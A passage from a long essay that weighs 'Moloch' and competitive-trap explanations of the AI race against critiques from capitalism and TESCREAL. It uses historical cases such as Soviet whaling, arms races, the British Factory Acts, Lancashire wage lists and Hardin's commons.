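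Alexander could accept most of this, since his garment-maker also makes decisions driven by profit. He would want to know whether one company could have decided differently and stayed in business, which the statement doesn't address. The statement also has more in common with the position it attacks than either side's tone suggests, because people who ask for a pause must think the race can be paused. The two sides disagreed mainly about which harms justified intervening and whether "powerful digital minds" deserved any attention.

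Two years later the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, took up the theme of inevitability in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for organizers and policymakers whose first chapter is called "AI's False Gods". According to a summary in the Digital Government Hub, the institute argues that stories about AGI, national competition and inevitable innovation obscure the concentration of the market in a few firms. *Artificial Power* also says that putting AI products everywhere gives their makers a power that goes "far beyond their deep pockets". A company whose software runs in hospitals, schools and ministries can influence the rules under which it competes, a power that a garment-maker on the edge of bankruptcy lacks.

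National competition is the part of the story most likely to be true. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the culture of AI safety, says in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that American policymakers fear losing their country's dominance, and that companies use this fear to get the regulation they want. That is a good reason to distrust a chief executive who brings up China, but a legislator can't learn from it whether a Chinese laboratory would carry on if American ones stopped.

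An argument can also treat AGI as inevitable without appealing to competition. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as the next stage of a human story thousands of years old. According to the paper, the essays turn the decisions of particular firms and investors into a historical logic "that no one chose". People who talk about Moloch dread the outcome that these essays present as welcome.

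### Beliefs or pressures

Torres has since given profit a much smaller role than the 2023 statement did. In the conversation with Hendrix, Torres says that profit largely explains an oil company, but that AI companies are an anomaly because profit is "only half of the picture", or maybe less. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a long history in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind, and Torres says they founded it because they thought superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history. Google bought the company in 2014, hoping to make money. Without the ideologies, Torres says, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now."

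A Marxist would find this explanation strange. If competition coerces capitalists from outside, as Marx argued, their private beliefs should matter little. They would invest in AI because it promised to replace expensive workers, and competition would force even a chief executive who had never heard of the singularity to do the same.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were all replaced by experienced executives from ordinary software companies who had no opinions about posthumans. If beliefs drive the race, the new leaders should drop research that has no customer in sight, put money into products with defined uses, and stop talking about both utopia and extinction. If competition drives it, they should spend about as much as before, because a leader who cut back would lose staff and investors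 to the other companies and be replaced by the board.

Gebru and Torres could reply that replacing four people wouldn't remove the ideology, because its funders and many of its believers would still be there. Ahmed found that some computer science professors had accepted money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to take a semester off teaching, and had thought of it as just another grant. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the TESCREAL paper, says that effective altruist and longtermist groups spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. In this way, beliefs can direct the work of people who don't share them. But an ideology that works through salaries and grants looks a lot like the structure that Marxists describe.

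OpenAI's history is a partial test of whether beliefs or market pressure drive the AI race. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit with no product, which its founders' beliefs explain much better than market pressure does. In 2019 it created a profit-seeking arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, because training large models cost more than donors would give.

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is closer to the thought experiment. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman had ties to effective altruism. After they left and a former head of Salesforce and a former Treasury secretary joined, the company did not slow down. This favours the structural explanation, though Altman, whom Torres calls a transhumanist, stayed.

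Meta is a harder case for Torres. Jaiswal does not list Mark Zuckerberg among the bundle's wealthy supporters, yet in January 2024 Zuckerberg committed his company to building general intelligence. Pressure from rivals explains why he joined the race, but not why the goal was "general intelligence" rather than a better way to sell advertisements. Torres has a point here, because somebody had to make that goal respectable first. Gebru remembers that about ten years before the Truthdig event, many people in her field laughed at Elon Musk's warnings about AI.

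Torres's claim that nobody would be talking about AGI without the movement is still too strong. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already set the goal of making machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots. So the movement can't have invented this goal, although it may well have revived it after most researchers had turned to narrower problems.

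The critics' remedies differ as well. Metcalf expects AI's future to be mundane, and thinks that business practices and "market needs" will constrain it. Jenna Burrell, the issue's other editor, wants a return to traditional engineering. If they are right, AI without the grand visions would be a fairly normal industry. In Wood's view, market needs caused the trouble and would remain even if the industry had no transhumanists left.

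### Replies from the left and from inside

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh answered from the left in a June 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argued that the acronym merges philosophies with incompatible principles into one sinister movement, and that the left has a futurist tradition worth defending. Their argument has some historical support. Wanting to transcend human limits does not commit anyone to free markets or to OpenAI. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal imagined redesigning human bodies and living in space, and both were Communists for part of their lives.

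Calling the paper a "conspiracy theory" seems unfair, because it describes open friendships, public donations and published books, and says many participants don't hold the views in question. Torres also concedes part of the left-futurist case. When Hendrix asks about alternatives to Silicon Valley's future, Torres mentions the complaint that leftists lack a comparably compelling vision and says there is "maybe something to that". Burrell doesn't want to set one grand vision against another.

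The complaint about guilt by association is harder to dismiss. Gebru says that the seven groups go to the same conferences and take part in each other's movements. Those ties are reasonable evidence of a social network but poor evidence of what any member believes. Accounts of the bundle include both Marc Andreessen, who thinks slowing AI would lead to deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organization that became MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt. An explanation that applies equally to both men doesn't yet explain why anyone takes part in the AI race.

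Torres answers that the accelerationists and the "doomers" want the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. But then a person's estimate of the risk decides what they do about the race, and the seven ideologies don't determine that estimate. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, also finds that longtermism can be a reason to pursue AGI or to criticize the pursuit. Longtermist arithmetic may even favour delay. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth waiting more than ten million years to colonize space.

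Gebru doubts that the calls to stop are sincere. She says that Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company the next day. He had in fact registered xAI earlier that month, which strengthens her point. She describes a cycle in which Google bought DeepMind, people alarmed by this founded OpenAI to develop AI more safely, and others, alarmed by OpenAI, left to found Anthropic. *Whose Safety?* likewise says that fear of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first."

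Building AGI first matters only if somebody else might build it. Suppose two founders care nothing for money. Each thinks an AGI from her own company would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an AGI from her rival's company a 30 per cent chance. If both work carefully, each is equally likely to finish first, so each puts the risk at 20 per cent. A founder who rushes alone raises her chance of finishing first to 80 per cent, but each company that rushes adds five percentage points to the risk. The table shows the total risk as one founder sees it.

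| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| She is careful | 20% | 31% |
| She rushes | 19% | 30% |

She thinks rushing lowers her risk by one percentage point, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both rush, and each faces a 30 per cent risk instead of the 20 per cent she could have had. If each had thought the other as careful as herself, neither would have had a reason to rush, because rushing would only have increased the risk. The belief that Gebru ridicules, that only we can be trusted to save humanity, creates this trap without any involvement from shareholders.

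## The defence that competitive traps exist without capitalism

The two founders in that example race because each distrusts the other's machine, not because they want money. Defenders of the Moloch framing can cite many such cases, and they argue that a multipolar trap needs only rivals, something valuable that a rival can sacrifice to get ahead, and no agreement that binds them all. Capitalist markets often meet these conditions, but so did ancient republics and rival empires, and so does the human body. If the defenders are right, many traps would remain after capitalism ended.

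### Traps without markets

In the last century of the Roman Republic, candidates for high office borrowed huge sums to pay for public games and bribes. A candidate who refused would probably lose to one who spent freely, but once they all spent, nobody had a better chance than before. The winners then had to recover the money, often from the provinces they went on to govern. Rome repeatedly passed laws against bribery, with little success. The city had moneylenders and busy markets, but it was not capitalist by Wood's definition.

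Cancer, which is on Alexander's list of traps, is even further from a market. Healthy cells divide only in response to chemical signals. A mutation can free one cell from that control, and its descendants multiply faster than surrounding cells until the body, which feeds them all, dies. The immune system provides a kind of enforcement by destroying many such cells early. Alexander adds that some cells may in turn exploit the rest of the tumour and slow its growth.

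The Roman and cellular cases follow the same pattern but work differently. Roman candidates could see what bribery cost them and could support a law against it. Cells have no preferences, so no cell is stuck in a situation it dislikes, and a threat of punishment can't deter it. A theory that covers both cases has to leave out whatever is special about people, including their ability to see a trap and discuss it.

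Defenders also argue that explaining a pressure doesn't mean approving of it. A historian who explains why Julius Caesar spent so much on bribes isn't recommending bribery. Understanding the pressure may even help a reformer choose a remedy, since a kinder owner can help garment workers only if competition lets him pay them more.

It is hard to establish whether the essay has helped anyone in this way. In an online discussion, one admirer said they would bet that it was among the five posts from its community that had done the most to lead people to try to do good. Another reader replied that it had inadvertently spread ignorance, because economists use the fish-farm story to argue for private property.

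### An argument against libertarians

Alexander used the lake story for a different purpose. In the essay he calls it the "core of my objection to libertarianism" and jokes that the next version of his long argument on the subject will be this one example repeated two hundred times. He aimed the original version, on Slate Star Codex, at people who believe that government is always wrong and private industry always right. He denied being a statist and wanted people to judge each policy on its merits. He thought the lake example was enough to refute anyone who assumed in advance that the market would do better.

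The same text contains a trap for consumers. Wanda sells widgets to a million customers for $100 a year each, and her competitor Wayland charges $150 for widgets that are just as good. Wanda then does something horrible that earns her an extra $10 million a year and offends every one of her customers. A customer who leaves pays $50 more, while Wanda loses $100 out of $100 million. The act becomes unprofitable only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and even then each of them would save $50 by staying and letting the others boycott her. Alexander overstates the boycott's effect by counting the full price of each lost sale as a loss, when Wanda also avoids the cost of making the widget. If a widget costs $60 to make, each departure costs her only $40, and the boycott needs more than 250,000 people. Voters could ban the act without guessing how many others would give up cheap widgets.

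It is odd to accuse Alexander of treating the market as a law of nature when he has made this argument. A socialist could still reply that his regulations leave the farms and the widget factory with their present owners, and that he has therefore argued against only one kind of capitalism. When he reposted the text in 2017, he said that it no longer completely reflected his views, although he did not think anything in it was outright false.

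His main historical example is less clear than he suggests. He blames the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland on resistance to regulation and says that strict quotas could have saved it. But Canada had been using quotas to limit competition between fishermen since the 1970s. The quotas stayed too high until the government closed the fishery in 1992, because government scientists overestimated the number of fish and ministers were reluctant to cut catches on which so many jobs depended.

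### Capitalism and the danger of AI

The journalist Garrison Lovely combined criticism of capitalism with fear of extinction in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Socialists writing about AI had mostly focused on discrimination and jobs, and Lovely complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. He knew the people who worried about this because he had volunteered as an organizer in effective altruism and once received a grant from one of its funds.

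The article does not mention Moloch, but parts of it describe the same mechanism. Lovely reports that Google panicked over a rival search engine that used OpenAI's technology and rushed out its chatbot Bard, although staff objected and employees had called it "a pathological liar". He quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubted that "intentions particularly matter" under such intense competition. Alexander makes the same point about his garment-maker.

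Lovely is more specific than Alexander about who applies the pressure. A developer at a leading laboratory told him that its leaders expected AI to make money unnecessary and sought profit mainly to raise funds, but that the investors then pressed them for profit. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but stayed after Google raised their salaries and stock awards. Torres's explanation fits the founding of these companies, and a Marxist one fits what happened after they were funded.

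Lovely also rejects the claim that nobody can stop AI. He writes that boosters keep repeating it, and that it becomes true if enough people believe it. He cites Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who observed that facial recognition looked inevitable in 2018, yet many places have since banned it. He ends by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

When he posted extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader challenged this conclusion. The reader accepted that capitalist competition makes AI more dangerous but denied that another system would do much better. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States, Japan or West Germany. It also had the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the explosion at Chernobyl. In China, the reader added, the state sets many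 of the AI industry's priorities for reasons of security and national strength.

Lovely replied that he had described the world as it is, without claiming much about how another system would behave. The philosopher David Chalmers had already told him that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. But Lovely found it interesting that all the leading laboratories were corporations. He argued that a firm seeks profit, while a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support. A government is also more likely to pay to reduce a risk that a firm would pass on to everyone else.

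Chernobyl is a hard case for that answer. The Soviet state owned the reactor and had to deal with the consequences of an accident, so it had the reason for caution that Lovely describes. Tests in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but officials did not correct the design before the accident three years later. The people who lived under the fallout couldn't vote those officials out. Public ownership may make a dangerous industry safer only where the public has some power over the state.

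The forum reader's evidence is also incomplete, because research spending measures effort, not recklessness. Even if the Soviet Union was as careless as its capitalist rivals, its carelessness may have had a cause other than rivalry.

A second reader thought capitalism probably does speed up AI, because anyone who buys computers can expect to profit from them. Planners who put a fifth of national income into computers, this reader argued, would gain little personally. The first reader agreed but thought the difference was too small to make capitalism the main way to understand the danger. Another reader would have preferred Lovely's closing line to be "optimisation versus humanity".

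Lovely returned to the subject in a 2026 book, *Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It*. According to its publisher, the book addresses three reasons people let the industry proceed: they don't know what it is attempting, don't believe it will succeed, or don't think they can stop it. A theory about pressure on firms doesn't cover these public beliefs, the third of which is close to what Fisher saw in his students.

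Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review of the book, says that Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy. He writes that "a tiny group of people" with enormous resources is trying to make everyone else obsolete, and that the companies have been open about wanting to do away with human labour. On this account, particular people are driving the race deliberately, which talk of Moloch tends to obscure. But members of that group can pursue this aim and also fear one another. The review also repeats Lovely's observation that AI has produced strange alliances, with Elon Musk on the same side as a large trade union and against the investor Marc Andreessen. Owners of capital do not all want the same thing from AI, so citing capitalism alone won't predict which side each of them takes.

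### Two superpowers and their bombs

The forum reader's first example, nuclear weapons, is also the best-known trap between states. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. By 1986 the two countries held nearly all of the world's roughly 70,000 warheads. Both would have been as safe, and spent less, with equal forces a tenth of the size, but neither wanted to have fewer than the other. The Soviet Union was caught in this trap even though its weapons industry had no shareholders.

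A critic can object that capitalism can drive an arms race even if only one side is capitalist. American companies profited from missiles, and during the 1960 election politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when it had only a handful of missiles that could reach America. When President Eisenhower left office in 1961, he warned the public about the influence of the arms industry. On this view, the capitalist United States drove the arms race and the Soviet Union had to keep up.

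The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China is therefore better evidence for the defenders. Both states had abolished most private enterprise, yet by the 1960s each regarded the other as an enemy. Their soldiers fought on the border in 1969. The Soviet Union moved large forces to the frontier, residents of Beijing dug shelters beneath the city, and both governments spent heavily on defence against each other. It is difficult to attribute this war scare to the pursuit of profit, although both states also faced the United States, so the case is not entirely free of capitalist influence.

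The history of biological weapons is evidence against a stronger form of the Moloch framing, in which nobody can stop alone. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then joined a 1972 treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. The anthrax that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a military laboratory. The capitalist power was able to give up a weapon that its rival kept making because it still had nuclear weapons.

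### Whales killed for the plan

Soviet whaling looks like even better evidence that a society can do enormous damage without capitalism. Norway and Japan, the other major whaling nations of the time, hunted whales for products people wanted to buy. The Soviet Union had little real demand for those products, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, and its crews often cut off the blubber for oil and left the rest to rot.

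Soviet fleets killed an estimated 534,119 whales between 1933 and the 1970s. They left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission, through which whaling nations agreed catch limits. The researcher Yulia Ivashchenko recovered the North Pacific figures from state archives in Vladivostok. Her husband gives the most extreme example in the Vashon Beachcomber, a local newspaper in Washington State. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales but killed almost 49,000, some 26,000 of them in just two years.

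*Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) reports that the fleets' largest factory ships could process 100 humpbacks or 200 small sperm whales in a day. National inspectors sailed with them most of the time, but mainly helped the crews fulfil the plan and routinely ignored illegal catches. Officials sent false figures abroad and kept the true ones at home for research and administration.

The plan set a production target for each year. Pacific Standard reports that captains who missed it could expect demotion, and their crews could lose their jobs. Such a system can destroy a whale population quickly. Suppose a population of 10,000 whales grows by 5 per cent a year, so that a fleet could take 500 a year forever. If the plan requires 1,000 a year, the fleet runs out of whales in the fifteenth year. A captain who takes only 500 loses his post in the first year, while one who meets the target will probably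 have retired before the whales run out.

Soviet whaling was a disaster without much of a market, but competition probably didn't cause it. In a multipolar trap, each rival does harm because the others would get ahead if it didn't. A Soviet captain would have had the same reason to kill too many whales even if his had been the only fleet in the world. The state owned all the ships and could have lowered every target with a single decision. The phrase "optimisation versus humanity", which another forum reader had suggested to Lovely, fits this case better than Moloch does, because the whalers were pursuing a bad target.

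Soviet whaling did involve some rivalry. Managers regularly encouraged crews and factories to outdo one another, with bonuses and honours for the winners, and this may have raised the catch. Unlike Mike, the fish farmer who refused to sign Alexander's Filter Pact, the Soviet Union joined the pact to limit whaling, but it cheated in secret and for years blocked a plan to put international observers on ships. Whaling nations agreed on such a plan in 1972, but even then Soviet and Japanese whalers sometimes monitored each other's catches in a way that let illegal hunting continue.

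A defender might go further and argue that Moloch still applies because captains were competing for promotion and ministries for money. But people pursue careers in every organization. If ambition is enough to make a trap, almost any bad decision by an official will count as one, and the term will no longer distinguish competitive races from mistakes.

Soviet whaling also poses a problem for Alexander's hope that a single power above all competition, which he calls a gardener, could protect what people value. The Soviet state did not fully fit that description, since it had foreign rivals, but it had nearly complete control over its own whaling industry. It used that control to demand more whales than the oceans could supply.

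### Tony Cliff's answer

The Trotskyist Tony Cliff set out a Marxist answer to the Soviet example in 1948, long before anyone raised that example against Lovely, and later expanded it into the book *State Capitalism in Russia*. He was arguing with other socialists about the nature of Stalin's regime, so applying his theory to Moloch means extending it.

Cliff conceded that the Soviet economy, taken by itself, did not look capitalist. It resembled one big factory, in which managers moved steel between workshops without having to win buyers. Nothing inside it forced the state to keep expanding. But the country faced richer capitalist states that might attack it. To match their tanks, it needed more steel and more machines to make it, so the government held down consumption and invested as much as possible in heavy industry. Cliff concluded that military rivalry had forced the Soviet Union to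 keep investing, as price competition forces a firm to reinvest its profits, and that its rulers had become a collective capitalist.

The early history fits his account well. Machines, materials and other means of production rose from less than two-fifths of Soviet industrial output in 1928 to about three-fifths in 1940. In 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced nations and must catch up in ten or go under.

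Cliff's theory explains the whaling less well. Sperm whale oil was a useful lubricant for precision machinery, but killing 49,000 humpbacks did little for military defence. A follower of Cliff could say that a state under military pressure comes to demand growth everywhere, even where it is useless. That is plausible, but planners could also have set foolish targets simply because tonnes of output are easy to count.

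A proper test of Cliff's explanation would require a large planned economy with no armed rivals. If its rulers let people consume more and stopped demanding constant growth, the explanation would have strong support, but if they went on as Stalin did, it would be hard to defend. No such country has existed. The split between China and the Soviet Union might have provided a partial test, because two planned economies were then in an arms race with each other. But Cliff's followers classified both as state capitalist, so by their definition that arms race was capitalist too.

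At that point the argument depends on what "capitalism" means. Cliff applied the word to industrial economies in which workers had lost control over production and rulers accumulated under outside pressure, not to every armed state. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel still thought this definition was too broad. He argued that capitalist firms compete by selling goods, whereas armies don't sell anything to each other.

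If Cliff's definition is right, Lovely's critic chose a bad example, because the Soviet Union was capitalist too. But the word "capitalism" then loses practical meaning. Most people who blame capitalism for the AI race expect public ownership to help, yet Cliff's theory implies that a publicly owned laboratory facing a foreign rival might behave just like a private one, which is very close to what the forum reader said.

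The Soviet Union also put pressure on the United States. After it launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA and spent much more on science education. If capitalist and planned economies can each force the other to invest through military rivalry, the rivalry explains the investment better than either side's economic system does. Cliff could still make the narrower claim that capitalism started the process.

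### Fierce races and mild ones

The defenders have good evidence that rivals can trap each other without capitalism, mostly from relations between states. But a mechanism that is present nearly everywhere can't explain why some races are fierce and others mild. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and had two much stronger enemies, yet for about four decades it kept only a few hundred warheads while the superpowers built tens of thousands. All three countries had rivals, and no treaty limited the size of China's arsenal. Something else caused the difference, perhaps China's poverty or Mao's belief that a small force was enough to deter an attack.

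The same problem appears on Alexander's lake. Nintil's reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, suggests that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. Suppose this means that each farmer counts a dollar of his neighbours' losses as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999, which he counts as a loss of about $50, so he still switches it off. He would keep the filter running only if he counted each dollar of their losses as about thirty cents or more.

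If the filter costs $40 a month instead of $300, a farmer gains only $39 by switching it off. Completely selfish farmers would still ruin the lake, but slightly unselfish ones would keep it clean without a king or a pact. At either price, a thousand rivals can each gain by polluting, and no agreement binds them. The outcome depends on the price of a filter and how much the farmers care about each other, and "Moloch" gives no information about either.

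The critics have spent more effort on questions of this kind. Wood explained why losing became fatal for an English tenant, and Polanyi explained what happened to workers who refused a bad wage. Their answers are hard to apply to AI. Alexander's garment-maker cuts wages because he is close to bankruptcy, but Google's parent company had made about $60 billion in profit in the year before it rushed out Bard, and could have survived a delay of several months. To explain why it hurried, one would have to know what its managers and shareholders feared losing, and how they would have treated a chief executive who waited.

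## Whether law, ownership and bargaining can change a competitive trap

The outcome on Alexander's lake also depends on who has to pay for dirty water, a rule the story leaves unstated. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and does $1,000 of damage. Engineering determines the first figure and biology the second, but who bears the damage depends on the law. Because the law lets him dump waste in other people's water for free, he bears only $1 of the damage, his neighbours bear the other $999, and he gains $299. If the law made him compensate them, he would lose $1,000 to save $300, so he would leave the filter on.

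Wood and Polanyi never discussed the lake, but this is their argument applied to it. Alexander could accept the arithmetic, since his original version has a King of the Lake who forces everyone to filter. The disagreement is about how easily people can change such rules, who pays when they do, and how widely the new rules apply.

### The lake under other rules

A right to compensation would be hard to use on this lake, because each polluter costs each neighbour only $1 a month, which is too little to sue over. A public authority could instead charge a monthly levy on every farm without a filter. The gain from switching off a filter would then be $299 minus the levy, so any levy above $299 would remove it. With a $300 levy, a farmer who pollutes while all the others filter would earn $699 a month, compared with $700 if he filtered.

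If the levy works, nobody pays it, so the authority must fund inspectors some other way. If it can afford to catch only one polluter in ten each month, the penalty must exceed $2,990 to have the same effect. Ten inspectors at $5,000 a month would cost each farm $50, leaving each farmer with $650 instead of nothing.

Common ownership would keep the lake clean without a penalty for polluting. Each filter would cost someone who owned all thousand farms $300 and save him $1,000 across the lake, so even if he cared only about profit, he would install every one and earn $700,000 a month. A state or a cooperative that owned the farms would have the same incentive, because it too would bear all the damage. This is awkward for socialists who want to use the example, since a private monopoly would clean the water just as well. The monopoly would also have no rival bidding for its workers or customers.

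Partial mergers might achieve nothing. Each $300 filter would save a company with 250 farms only $250, so four such companies would leave the lake as dirty as a thousand small ones did. Three companies that each owned a third of the farms would clean it, because a filter pays for itself once its owner has more than 300 farms.

A cooperative has a different weakness, which is that it can end the trap over filters but may create another over unpaid extra work. If a thousand members share all income equally, a member who switches off his filter adds $300 to the common pot and takes $1,000 out, so his own share falls by 70 cents. But if he gives up a Sunday to mend nets and this brings in $50, his share rises by only 5 cents.

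### Who pays for a wage floor

Alexander's garment-maker can't raise wages alone. Imagine a hundred such firms, each paying its workers $5 a shirt. Cloth and rent cost another $4, and the shirts sell for $10, so the owners keep $1 on each. An owner who paid $6 a shirt on his own would have to work for nothing or charge more than his rivals.

A law or union agreement now requires all hundred firms to pay $6. If the price rises to $10.70 and weekly sales drop from 100,000 shirts to 95,000, the costs are distributed as follows.

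| Group | Weekly change |
|---|---|
| 950 workers who keep their jobs | +$95,000, or $100 each |
| Customers, on the shirts they still buy | −$66,500 |
| Owners | −$33,500 |
| 50 workers who lose their jobs | −$25,000, or $500 each |

Customers pay most of the increase. The owners lose $28,500 to thinner margins and $5,000 on shirts they no longer sell. The fifty dismissed workers each lose far more than anyone else, at least until they find other work. If customers hardly noticed the higher price, there might be no dismissals. If a foreign supplier still paid $5 a shirt and charged $10, the hundred firms could not raise their prices, and they would all be in the same position as the one generous owner before.

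The example also suggests a way to tell trapped owners from unwilling ones, which Alexander's essay doesn't provide. If competition is all that stops an owner from paying more, he has a reason to support a rule that binds his rivals too, so an owner who objects to such a rule is probably unwilling.

### Twenty-six potteries ask for a law

In a note to *Capital*, Marx reports that 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to protect the children in their trade. The firms deplored what the work did to the children but said they could not prevent it by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers." Marx cites them to show that competition coerces capitalists whatever their intentions.

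H. A. Bruce, the minister who brought in the resulting bill, described the petition to the House of Commons in 1864. According to Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*, he said a private agreement would have failed because only some employers would have joined it. Mike wrecked the Filter Pact in the same way. Bruce added that the petitioners had asked for a commission of inquiry. Marx dates the petition to early 1863, the year the commission published it, but it is probably a little older, because the Peel Web, a history site, dates the commission to 1862.

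The potteries employed about 4,500 children between eight and twelve and another 6,500 young people under eighteen. The best masters worked the children for eleven or twelve hours a day, and the worst for up to fourteen. Many of the children turned a potter's wheel by hand or carried wet clay into drying rooms at 120 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit.

Competition between firms explains only part of this. Adult potters, not the firms, hired many of the boys. Some of these men idled on Monday and Tuesday, then made up the time with very long days later in the week. The boys had to keep pace for the same wage. Many workmen petitioned against the bill. The manufacturers said they could not stop the practice themselves without risking disorder and late orders.

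The masters' spokesmen in Parliament asked for a ban on employing children under ten, but the government instead extended the half-time system of the textile mills, under which children under thirteen worked at most six and a half hours a day and went to school. The Spectator reported that the bill passed its second reading without a division, and called the half-time system the most useful part of the bill.

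Before the Act, pottery owners had complained that its demands were impossible to meet. Marx writes that within sixteen months they had overcome every obstacle. Firms began to press the water out of liquid clay instead of boiling it off, and new drying stoves used less fuel. Earthenware cost no more to make, and exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the three previous years. The export figure is weak evidence, because those years coincided with the American Civil War, which had disrupted one of the trade's biggest markets. The new methods are better evidence, because owners found them quickly once they could no longer rely on children's long hours, though some might have adopted them anyway.

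Marx also says that small masters could not afford the new equipment and that the Factory Acts hastened their decline. Wedgwood's firm may well have been sincere, but it also stood to gain from a law that would hurt its weakest competitors. Alexander's essay leaves open how reform can start among people who only follow their incentives. This case suggests an answer, since a rule that costs everyone something can still be profitable for those it costs least.

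The case also supports the critics because the potters' children were still unprotected in the 1860s as legislators had left them out. A commission had described similar conditions about twenty years earlier, and Parliament had limited children's hours in textile mills since 1833.

### A law without inspectors

Passing laws was not enough without effective enforcement. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but, Marx says, voted no money to enforce them, and mill owners ignored them. The Act of 1833 was harder to ignore, but it let a child's permitted hours fall at any time in a fifteen-hour day. Owners moved children between rooms and shifts so that inspectors could not tell how long each had worked. Law-abiding manufacturers complained to Parliament that cheats were undercutting them.

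The courts gave inspectors little help at first. When Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions against owners who used shifts to evade a later law, the magistrates supported him in only one. An Act of 1850 resolved the problem by letting women and young people work half an hour longer each day, but only between six in the morning and six in the evening. If an inspector found a girl working at her loom at seven in the evening, that was now evidence of a crime.

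Marx calls the 1850 Act a compromise between masters and men. The factory inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor, in an account included in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*, says the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, proposed it. Either way, the workers gave up some of the time they had won in exchange for a rule that inspectors could check.

People had predicted that such limits would ruin the mills. According to Hansard, Lord Shaftesbury told the Lords in July 1864 that an inspector had found wages generally up by about 12 per cent, although hours had fallen. The value of cotton exports had risen from £18.8 million in 1844 to £33.4 million in 1858. These figures refute the prediction, but they don't show that shorter hours helped, because trade was growing for many other reasons.

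### The weavers of Blackburn

In 1871, when raw cotton was expensive, the cotton masters of Blackburn all agreed, without an Act of Parliament, to run their mills for shorter hours until late November. Marx reports that the richer firms used the lull to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then begged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money. Three years later a new Act cut the working day in textile factories by half an hour. In Spartacus Educational's *1874 Factory Act*, Cooke-Taylor credits the Act to the textile workers' "powerful and well disciplined trade union."

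The same town had more success with wages. Weavers were paid for each length of cloth, and in 1853 Blackburn's employers and weavers agreed on a standard list of prices. In 1892 a uniform list replaced the local ones across most of Lancashire's weaving towns. It adjusted the price for width, the number of threads and much else, so that a firm could not gain by paying less than its neighbour for the same work. Firms still competed fiercely, but over machinery, yarn and orders. For about forty years, with hardly any help from the state, a union and an employers' association gave weaving firms a fairly good version of the guarantee that Alexander's garment-maker lacked.

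The agreed wage list failed when the cotton trade collapsed. Britain exported about 7 billion yards of cotton cloth in 1913 and about 2 billion in the early 1930s. Desperate firms outside the employers' association paid less than the list, and some members followed them. Employers and unions then turned to Parliament. An Act of 1934 let them ask the government to make their agreed rates compulsory for every weaving firm, and the first order took effect in 1935.

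That made undercutting illegal in Lancashire, but mills in Japan and India could still pay what they liked, and British exports kept falling. Bargaining had changed the rules for every weaving firm that the union or Parliament could reach, but not for the foreign mills, which now mattered most.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave this kind of problem its most famous name in "The Tragedy of the Commons", an article in *Science* in 1968. He imagined a pasture open to all. To use invented numbers, suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner $100 but eats grass worth $150 to the group. The owner bears only $15 of that loss, so he gains $85 while the group as a whole loses $50. Every herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding cows, which is why Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

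Hardin proposed a remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and he considered both private property and public control. His real subject was population. He wanted people to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked, and he complained that the welfare state shielded parents from the consequences.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying the option the herdsmen lacked, talking to each other. In the standard theory, as Ostrom (2002) describes it in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, all the users are alike and want short-term profit, anyone can join them, and they never communicate or try to change the rules. These assumptions rule out self-government from the start. Critics make the same complaint about the Moloch framing, although Ostrom was writing about economists, before Alexander's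 essay appeared.

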